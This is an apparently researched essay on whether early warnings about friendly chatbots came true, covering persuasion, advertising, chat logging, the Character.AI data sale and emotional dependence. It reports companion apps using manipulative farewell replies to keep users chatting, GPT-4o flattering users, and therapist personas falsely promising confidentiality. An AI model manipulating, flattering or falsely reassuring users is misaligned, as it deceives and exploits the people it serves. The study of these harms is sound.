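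Later legal work has both helped and hurt the argument. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran experiments on "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. According to a review at Jotwell, they concluded that undue influence was the most promising existing legal tool against such designs. If they are right, the gap in the law is smaller than Kerr thought. But courts usually decide whether marketing is deceptive by asking if it would have misled a hypothetical reasonable consumer. Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) reports that lawyers see personalised advertising weakening this test. Chatbots make the problem worse because every customer reads a different message.

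### Advertisements reach the assistants

Companies later built chatbots that hundreds of millions of people chose to use, and then looked for ways to earn money from them, a pattern ActiveBuddy's executives would have recognised.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and began the following month with American adults who used the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and stop them from influencing what ChatGPT wrote. It also said it would keep conversations private from advertisers and not show ads near subjects such as health and politics.

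OpenAI had already begun charging some online shops a fee on each sale made through ChatGPT in September 2025, when it started letting Americans buy from them without leaving the chatbot. It said the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT displayed.

Its rivals made different choices. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads or paid product placements. Google put labelled ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to help choose the ads they saw on Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk came closest to ActiveBuddy's old pitch when he told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions made by Grok, the assistant from his company xAI.

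OpenAI's promise resembles the one RecipeBuddie's team made to itself, but it is harder to check because ChatGPT has no script to search for lines that favour a sponsor. Users can see the label on an ad but not whether money has affected the answer above it. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect a small bias towards paying companies spread over millions of different replies.

Conversational programs did become a sales channel, as forecast, but in a different way. ActiveBuddy expected the bot to sell as a friend would, by recommending things. People came to modern assistants mainly for help with writing, facts and code, and the companies that carry ads have mostly promised to keep them out of the assistants' recommendations. As in the Cheez-It test, the ads reach people who have just typed what they are interested in.

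### What does the persuading?

Even without advertisers, companies could train a chatbot to change people's minds, and researchers have measured how well that works. Most of the large experiments concern politics, where researchers can easily ask people's opinions before and after a conversation.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party, which they could use to tailor their arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition they debated before and after the debate.

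GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the personal facts. In debates where it and human opponents were not equally persuasive, it was more persuasive 64% of the time. Participants' odds of ending up agreeing more were 81% higher than against a human opponent, with an uncertainty range of 26% to 161%. An 81% rise in the odds would turn an even chance into roughly 64%. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a person.

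That result fitted Kerr's argument because it suggested that personal data mattered a great deal, but a much larger study found otherwise. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and whether it had information about the person.

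Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. The most effective instruction told the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

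The same study tested deep canvassing, a technique close to building rapport, in which canvassers draw out a person's views and listen sympathetically before making their case. Models told to do this were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade, possibly because sympathetic listening takes up turns they could have used for arguments.

On this evidence, chatbots persuaded people mainly through the amount of information they gave, and friendliness had little effect. On personal data, Hackenburg's result deserves more weight than Salvi's because the sample was over 80 times larger and covered many models. But the conversations were short and the program was new to the participants, so we can't infer how persuasive a companion chatbot could be after a year. Shopping is also different from politics. Facts may matter less when someone is choosing a T-shirt than when they are forming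 an opinion on rent control, and a recommendation from someone with good taste may matter more.

The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Part of Kerr's legal worry was that a bot could persuade people without ever making a false statement about the product. But if modern chatbots persuade mainly by making many factual claims, some of them wrong, the old law of misrepresentation could apply.

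### "One more thing" before you go

Friendliness more clearly affects how much time people spend with a chatbot, and companies sell that time too. The MIT experiments with CASPER and Laura had shown that warmth makes people want to stay with a program. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users try to leave.

Researchers found that people often say goodbye to a chatbot even though they could just close the app. Farewells appeared in 12% to 23% of the conversations they studied from three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the company can tell that the user is about to leave. Companies that run companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to try to keep the user from leaving.

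The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six of the apps, in 200 conversations each. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the chatbot's reply. Typical manipulative replies asked why the user was leaving so soon, or implied that the chatbot would suffer alone. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for those five is 37.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation and produced no manipulative replies.

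Next they tested whether such lines work. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, chose one of three goodbyes to send, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

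| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "One more thing" to say first | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages people sent after the curiosity line. The increase is so large partly because people who got a polite farewell sent almost nothing. The line added about 80 seconds to a conversation, which is little for one person on one evening but adds up for a company with millions of users who say goodbye every day.

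Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Those who got the "one more thing" line stayed out of curiosity, while those who got the more aggressive lines often stayed to object, and some of them were angry. In 250 conversations where people wrote back, three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm.

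From a consumer's point of view, the backlash fell on the wrong tactics. People who read about the chatbot that begged or grabbed were much more likely to want to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity line was the most effective of the five and did not measurably increase any of these reactions, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Luguri and Strahilevitz had likewise found that the subtle dark patterns they tested worked best, while aggressive ones provoked resistance. In a thesis on CASPER, Klein had offered the reassurance that customers would eventually see through a program that only pretended to help, but these results show them doing so mainly when the tactics are clumsy.

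The audit doesn't prove that anyone at these companies planned the clingy lines. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a language model playing a jealous boyfriend will naturally object when the user leaves. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander mostly wrote about designers who intend to persuade, so several of their rules barely apply to lines that no designer wrote. Their rule on predictable outcomes does apply, at least now that the research is public. A company can test for these replies and train the model to stop, and Flourish shows that an app can work without them.

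Another of the experiments counts against reading the farewells as proof that Kerr was right about friendship. The researchers gave 1,160 people either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation before the goodbye, and the curiosity line worked equally well after both, so it didn't depend on building up a relationship first. The chatbot used curiosity and ordinary good manners, which people extend to strangers too. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might have more force in much longer relationships.

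Kerr's account of friendly chatbots has therefore been partly borne out. He was right that a program could use people's social habits to get them to act against their own intentions without making a false statement about any product, and that the law had no obvious answer. Companion apps now do this, and they gain users' attention from it. There is still little evidence that people buy products because a chatbot they think of as a friend recommended them.

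## Did private conversation become commercial data?

A chatbot that sells nothing can still make money for the company that runs it, because the company can keep what people type. Ian Kerr and Marcus Bornfreund argued this in a 2005 article, *BuddyBots*. In Kerr's summary, companies exploit users' trust in friendly bots to carry out "clandestine consumer profiling", and they collect private communications without lawful consent.

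### How friendship was supposed to fill the logs

In their article of the same year, Steeves and Kerr described how a company could record every conversation and use the records to make its bot a better imitation of a friend. People would confide more in a more convincing bot, giving the company more revealing records with which to improve it further. Advertisers could then target people using what they had said in confidence. Steeves and Kerr also feared "more sinister forms of surveillance" but didn't say who would carry it out. Police and intelligence agencies are the obvious candidates.

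Steeves and Kerr judged this against the fair information principles, a set of rules for handling personal data. A company that follows them says why it wants the data before collecting it, and gets the person's informed consent. It collects only what that purpose requires, and asks again before using the data for anything else. Canada's standards association published a version of these principles in 1996, and the Canadian code for online shopping that they applied to chatbots repeats it.

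Steeves and Kerr argued that ActiveBuddy broke all of these rules. Its privacy policy gave little more reason for logging conversations than "in order to enhance your experience". They called this "disingenuous at best", because they believed the real reason was to trick people into thinking they were chatting with friends. If the stated purpose was false, users had not consented to the real one. And since almost any fact about a person might "enhance" a conversation with them, the rule against collecting more than necessary did not limit anything.

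The critics were probably too sure about ActiveBuddy's motive for keeping logs. The company also needed them to count messages for its clients and to find questions its bots couldn't answer, and both uses improve a user's experience in ordinary ways. The complaint about vagueness is stronger because it holds even if ActiveBuddy meant well.

They also did not think a longer privacy policy would help, citing a 2003 survey by Joseph Turow in which 57% of adults wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information.

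### What ActiveBuddy had on its users

ActiveBuddy must have kept logs, since it knew how much of its traffic was "inane chat". Its patent also describes a stored profile with details such as the user's town.

Steeves and Kerr quote a more ambitious plan for ActiveBuddy's logs, which would let the bots "understand a user's emotions, schedules, and so on", and remark in a footnote that the company's privacy policy did not go as far. There is no good evidence that ActiveBuddy achieved this. Storing a user's town is much simpler than recording their moods. When writers used transcripts to improve a script, they made the bot slightly better to talk to for all users, but did not add to the information it held about any one of them.

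The company's finances suggest the same. Detailed emotional profiles of millions of teenagers would have been about ActiveBuddy's most valuable asset, yet it struggled to pay its bills.

Befriending users may not have been the best way to get personal data at the time. Another of Steeves and Kerr's examples is Tickle, a website of personality quizzes, which linked people's results to their name, date of birth, postcode, education and relationship status. People filled in the form because they wanted to see their results. Tickle probably collected more data useful to advertisers from one quiz than ActiveBuddy did from weeks of small talk.

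### Feeling watched

Ryan Calo, then at Stanford Law School, used Kerr's ELLEgirlBuddy example to make a different point in *People Can Be So Fake*, a draft article from September 2009. While privacy scholars worried about what computers collect, process and pass on, Calo argued that a humanlike design can harm privacy even if the company records nothing, because people react to it as though somebody were there.

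The main example is Ms. Dewey, a search engine that Microsoft ran as a promotion. An actress on video stood behind the search box, commented on what people looked up, and tapped on the screen if they took too long. Microsoft presumably logged the searches, as any search engine would. But encryption or anonymous storage can't undo the loss to a person who hesitates to type an embarrassing query in front of Ms. Dewey. Calo thought people need time when they feel unobserved to work out who they are, and that talking machines in cars and bedrooms would give them less of it.

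Calo drew on experiments in which adding a virtual person to a computer interface made people disclose less about themselves, present themselves more favourably and skip sensitive questions. Such effects appeared even when experimenters carefully explained that nobody would see the results.

This is a problem for the cycle that Steeves and Kerr described. If people are more guarded with a more humanlike program, better imitation should produce logs that reveal less about them.

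Other research of the time supported Kerr, though. In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Youngme Moon, who worked on the CASPER experiment with Klein and Picard, found that people disclosed more intimate things to a computer if it first disclosed something about itself. In one exchange, the computer said it seldom reached its potential because users rarely needed its full speed, then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life.

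The two findings are compatible. A face seems to make people feel judged, while a computer's disclosures about itself prompt people to share things in return. ELLEgirlBuddy had no face and made many personal disclosures, including invented worries about its body, so it was much closer to Moon's computer than to Ms. Dewey.

Calo warned that chatbots like Ms. Dewey would make people feel watched, whatever the company recorded. This has not come true so far for text chatbots, since people type things into them that they would hardly tell a librarian. But Calo also argued that the debate should focus on any mismatch between how watched people feel and how much a company actually records. With today's assistants, the larger problem is that people feel unobserved while the company keeps a copy of what they type.

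### What the assistants keep

Steeves and Kerr were right about logging. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train their models on customers' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. The researchers also found that the policies often left out essential information about what the companies did.

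The details varied, and they kept changing:

- Anthropic had generally not trained on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it asked users to accept a new policy with the permission already switched on. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees and for about 30 days if not.
- Google's default for its Gemini app in 2025 was to keep chats for 18 months. It could keep copies that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original.
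- OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, and then normally erased them within 30 days. Users had to opt out if they didn't want it to train on their chats.

Companies that buy these assistants for their staff generally get stricter terms, under which the developer doesn't train on their data unless they agree. Consumers get weaker protection by default, though the fair information principles would suggest the reverse, since corporate buyers have lawyers to read the contract.

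The early critics did not foresee that developers would train models on conversation logs. Steeves and Kerr expected the logs to help a bot imitate a friend. Developers mostly use them to improve a model at all kinds of tasks, including code and tax questions, and then offer that model to all their customers. Nearly everyone's conversations therefore have some value to developers, even if they contain no secrets.

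Training models on conversations also makes consent harder to take back. Kerr argued in a 2006 article with Jennifer Barrigar and Jacquelyn Burkell that Canadian privacy law treats consent as ongoing, so people can generally withdraw it at any time. A company can delete a chat when the user withdraws consent, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from the chat, so in practice withdrawal applies only to future training.

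In one clear case, training on users' reactions helped make a chatbot a more ingratiating companion, though nobody had intended that. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users absurdly. The company later explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that its changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

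Memory comes closer to what ActiveBuddy had planned. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, and Google gave Gemini a similar feature, on by default, that August. An assistant with this feature can ask how a user's job interview went. This is roughly what ActiveBuddy said its logs of "emotions, schedules, and so on" would make possible about twenty years earlier. The expected improvement in imitation did happen, but it came from general training and memory, which companies adopted mainly to make assistants more useful.

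### Why people tell chatbots so much

The step from friendship to disclosure is the weakest part of the cycle, although people do disclose a great deal. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) analysed real conversations with OpenAI's models and found detailed sexual preferences and specific drug habits. It also found names and other identifying details in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code.

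Someone who pastes in a letter from the immigration office for translation reveals their name, address and legal status. They do it because they want the letter in English, and they would have given the same data to a cold, rude translator. The conversations studied came from people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers collect them, so more cautious users are probably missing from the sample. That makes the level of disclosure hard to generalise, but anyone who wants a letter translated this way still has to share its contents.

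*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues working with OpenAI, estimated that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were about games and role play. On a service handling billions of messages a day, 1.9% is still tens of millions a day. But most of the personal information in a general assistant's logs comes from requests for help.

Companion chatbots fit the old argument much better. Character.AI is a service where people chat with invented characters. Its customers typically spend two hours a day on it and have told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, according to a Justice Department filing described in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. Even here, it's hard to separate the effect of a character's friendliness from the effect of its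 claim to be a therapist, since people expect to confide in therapists.

The predicted link between friendship and disclosure therefore holds, but only for a smaller group of people, whose records are the most sensitive. A privacy rule aimed only at bots that pretend to be friends would protect these people but would not cover the immigration letter.

There is also little evidence that the cycle speeds up over time. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same people for many months and find that each improvement in the chatbot led them to share more personal details. Conversations grew longer during the same period that models improved, chatbots gained memory, and hundreds of millions of people started using them, so the totals alone can't show whether the cycle is speeding up.

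### Advertisers, courts and other readers

In December 2025, Meta began using people's chats with its assistant to choose which content and advertisements to show them. For example, Meta said that someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups or advertisements for boots. Users could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta promised not to use conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, and it left out the European Union, the UK and South Korea at first.

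Steeves and Kerr's forecast that advertisers would exploit an intimate friendship has been borne out, except that Meta excludes some of the most intimate subjects from ad targeting. Its software still has to process a message about depression in order to exclude it.

In a 2018 article, too late to count as early foresight, Kerr argued that a machine can diminish someone's privacy without human oversight, because it can form beliefs about them and act on those beliefs in ways that affect their opportunities. Meta could reply that no person reads these chats, which many people would find reassuring, but Kerr's argument would still apply. The stakes are low for hiking boots, but they would be much higher if an insurer used the same technique.

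The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, although the users who wrote them had no part in the dispute. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

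Criminal investigators have also used chats, which is closer to the surveillance that Steeves and Kerr had in mind. When federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles, they cited pictures of a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to make. They had a named suspect, so this was more like searching someone's letters than mass surveillance.

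Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, warned of a larger danger in 1976. As Calo recounts, he wondered why the US Defense Department was funding speech recognition research, and suspected that it wanted to monitor telephone calls. Governments could already tap telephones, but a person had to listen to each call, and Weizenbaum thought the labour involved might be the only reason many countries did so little wiretapping. A machine could discard the dull calls and transcribe the rest. Today's language models can do this with chat logs, which are already text and stored on companies' servers. There is no public evidence of a government reading assistants' logs in bulk, so this part of the warning has not been borne out so far, but lack of staff would no longer prevent it.

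### Character.AI's chats go up for sale

Steeves and Kerr worried about what a chatbot company would do with its logs while it was in business. They might also have asked who would get the logs if it failed. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' information but tried to sell it when the company collapsed in 2000. Regulators objected, and a subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, eventually paid to have the customer list destroyed. In 2005, the year of the BuddyBots article, Congress changed bankruptcy law so that courts could appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise on such sales.

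Character.AI's collapse tested that system on far more sensitive material. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirmed, and proposed to sell or license nearly everything it owned. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company had stored every exchange between users and characters on its servers.

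Users' beliefs about those records had little to do with the company's legal terms. Smalley reports that when people asked whether their conversations were private, a chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes tests by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But the privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer.

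Character.AI's staff may not have written those reassuring lines, since therapists promise confidentiality and a model playing one is likely to produce the same promise. The effect on the user is the same either way, and it's worse than that of ActiveBuddy's vague "enhance your experience", because the promise is specific and the company had no intention of keeping it in a sale.

The Justice Department's office asked for a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered an appointment, according to a release from North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The states also proposed nine conditions for protecting users, but the company's 48-page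 draft contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found nothing in the proposed agreement that required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limited how it could use or pass on the data.

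On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from Washington, D.C., and 41 Republican- and Democratic-led states, formally objected to the planned sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) puts the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, plus a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the person. The buyer could resell the data and would not have to honour requests to delete it. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data.

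The auction went ahead on 1 December, and the objection seems to have had some effect. The next day, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney, which had owned most of Toysmart, won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and some of its legal claims for $20 million. Both sales need the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

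Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories move to the new owner with the platform. Character.AI says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running. The distinction is reasonable, since most users presumably want their characters to remember them, and deleting the chats would wreck the product. But the users didn't choose this buyer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before a company sells their data, which is close to what the fair information principles require.

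Minors' accounts and the data attached to them will not go to the buyer. Character.AI did not mention deleting them, so they may stay with the bankrupt company for now. Its promise excludes only the accounts of users under 18. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025, so people who confided in its characters at 17 may now hold adult accounts containing those conversations. The attorneys general had asked for protection for chats that people wrote as minors, which would cover those conversations.

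Jones raises a further problem, which excluding accounts can't solve. The company also put its models up for sale, and it may have built them from data it had no right to use. If it trained them on teenagers' conversations, the buyer will get some of what the models learned from those chats, even if it receives none of them.

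## Did people become emotionally dependent on chatbots?

Deleting Character.AI's chats and characters would have kept users' secrets safe, but many people would have lost companions they talked to every day. Critics had predicted this kind of attachment decades before the company existed, though they disagreed about what was wrong with it.

### What the critics objected to

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, so she knew it was only a program. Yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told this story in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he also described psychiatrists who hoped to turn the program into an automatic therapist. He was shocked that a short session with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He would have objected to a much better program too,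 because he thought people help each other with their troubles by sharing in the experience of them, and that nobody should give this work to a machine, even one that got results.

Sherry Turkle, who was one of the readers of Klein's thesis on CASPER, studied how children and old people behaved with robot toys. In *A Nascent Robotics Culture* (2006), she described an elderly woman, sad about a break with her son, who comforted herself by stroking a robot seal called Paro and telling it that she knew life was hard. Turkle accepted that the woman felt better, but asked what it does to people to get comfort from something that cannot care about them. In *Alone Together* (2011), she argued that people were coming to expect less of each other.

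The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the strictest argument in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). In his view, owners of real dogs benefit largely because the dog is pleased to see them. A robot dog isn't pleased about anything, so its owners can get the same benefit only by deceiving themselves, at some level, about what it is. Sparrow thought people have a weak duty to see the world as it is, so owners who indulge in the pretence do something slightly wrong, and companies that encourage it do something worse. The argument doesn't depend on anyone suffering, so it applies equally to an owner who is happy with the robot for years.

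In November 2004, The Washington Times reported on Rosalind Picard's work and quoted Connie Bertka, who ran a programme on science, ethics and religion at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Bertka wondered what would follow if computers could respond emotionally. "Will people get attached to them?" she asked.

### The designers' reply

Picard was more hopeful. In the same article she imagined a phone that could sense stress in someone trying not to overeat and call with a reminder, as a relative or therapist might. She compared it to "carrying around a trained psychiatrist", which many people would prefer to an hour's appointment every other week.

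Klein defended the idea more fully in the thesis, arguing that people get real comfort from cats and dogs, which probably don't understand what is upsetting them. A tired therapist may respond in the right ways while thinking about something else, and the client can still leave feeling heard. Klein also thought that good listeners were rare and that a program that listened well might teach its users to do the same. Timothy Bickmore, who built the exercise adviser Laura and tested it with Picard, had a medical reason for making machines seem caring, since patients who feel cared for tend to stick to their treatment.

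The designers thought that people knew they were dealing with a machine but still felt real relief, and that many users had nobody better to talk to.

The comparison with pets is the weakest part of this argument. A dog may not understand its owner's divorce, but it has feelings about its owner, and Sparrow's point was that a robot has none. Klein recognized this problem and found simulated sympathy more troubling than simulated empathy, because sympathy implies feelings as well as understanding. Klein also worried that people used to flawless artificial kindness might become less receptive to kindness from people.

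### Attachment without much illusion

The most careful test of whether people get attached to chatbots comes from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified the pattern in a language model's internal calculations that went with behavior aimed at befriending the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions of the model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that claimed to have emotions and experiences. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

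The friendly versions made people more attached. Their users scored six points higher than users of the cold versions on a 100-point scale of how sad they felt when conversations ended. But people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and only four points more by the twentieth. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of saying goodbye were half as high in a separate group who had talked to it only once, a month earlier.

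The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. That figure covers all five versions of the AI, including the cold ones, and friendliness itself accounted for only about one extra case in every 23 people. Among people who also discussed emotional topics rather than politics, it was one in 11. Some of the rise in sadness came in the last week, as a normal reaction to knowing they were about to lose access.

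On average, participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, and most did not believe that AI was conscious. The friendly versions shifted both beliefs, so some of the most attached people may also have been the most deceived. But people grew most attached to a moderately friendly version, not the one that made the strongest claims to feelings and a life of its own. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that moderate version.

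Users also reacted strongly when companies took a chatbot's personality away. In February 2023 the maker of Replika, a companion app, stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role play. Users wrote that their partners had turned cold overnight, and moderators of the app's main forum posted contacts for suicide-prevention services. The company restored the feature for existing customers a month later.

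OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, whose tone many people found flat. *Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) describes a backlash so strong that the company partly restored the old model within 24 hours. That April, OpenAI had had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because of the model's flattery. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day.

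Not all of those who protested were grieving. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o or preferred how it wrote, and people often complain when software they use changes suddenly. Still, *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to dependent users, cites research documenting grief over model changes on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The forum's members are a self-selected group, but they know their partners are AIs.

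People did become attached to chatbots, as predicted. The idea that attachment would need a convincing illusion has not held up so far, and Weizenbaum's secretary was evidence against it from the start. Sparrow could reply that people can know something in general and forget it in the moment. That is true, but people also cry at films without believing that anyone has died, and few philosophers would say that this violates a duty to see the world as it is.

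### How long does the comfort last?

The best evidence for the designers comes from Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on chatbots' manipulative farewells. His team's paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, including in an experiment where they did so daily for a week. People who sent more messages felt more relief. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or talking to a businesslike assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, attributes the effect to people feeling heard.

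Talking to a stranger is a weak comparison, though, for people who could call a friend. The same review describes a study in which texting a companion chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. The human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly in person first, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Surveys of users are more favourable to chatbots. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) cites a Stanford survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Ninety per cent said they were lonely, compared with 53% of American students generally, and more than 63% credited the app with easing their loneliness or anxiety. This supports the claim that many users lack someone to talk to. It is weaker evidence that the app works, since people who found it useless had probably stopped using it before the survey.

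Longer experiments have found little lasting benefit or harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to chat with Replika every day for three weeks with people assigned to play word games, and found no significant difference in their social lives. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people who used the friendly version ended up with about the same emotional and social health as those who used the cold one. Conversations improved people's mood in the moment, but that effect shrank over the weeks.

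In a result that went against the designers, people who spent the month of that trial discussing personal and emotional subjects ended it in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics. The difference was a tiny 0.06 standard deviations, and it seems to have come from the politics group improving, not from the emotional group getting worse. The talks about feelings probably did no damage, but they weren't much of a substitute for therapy either.

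### What OpenAI and MIT could not separate

The best-known trial came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, where Picard's group had done its work. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (typing, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got an impersonal one, and the rest could talk about anything.

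Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But all nine groups used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused these changes or whether something else did, such as the time of year. Emotional dependence was low to begin with, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

The first version of the paper reported that, after adjusting for time spent chatting, people who used voice did a little better than people who typed. This adjustment is a problem because the voices themselves led people to chat longer. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed, so the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. In a revised version, the researchers reported no significant effect of either the voice or the topic they had assigned.

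The finding that held up was that people who chose to use the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than light users, even after the researchers allowed for everyone's starting scores. Because the study did not assign people to heavy or light use, this does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, though newspapers often read it that way. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week, for example, might have felt lonelier and also spent more evenings with ChatGPT, which would produce the same data.

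### Are lonely people using chatbots, or are chatbots making people lonely?

The same problem affects surveys, including one by Gallup of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. 404 Media reported the results in November 2026 in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Of the respondents, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

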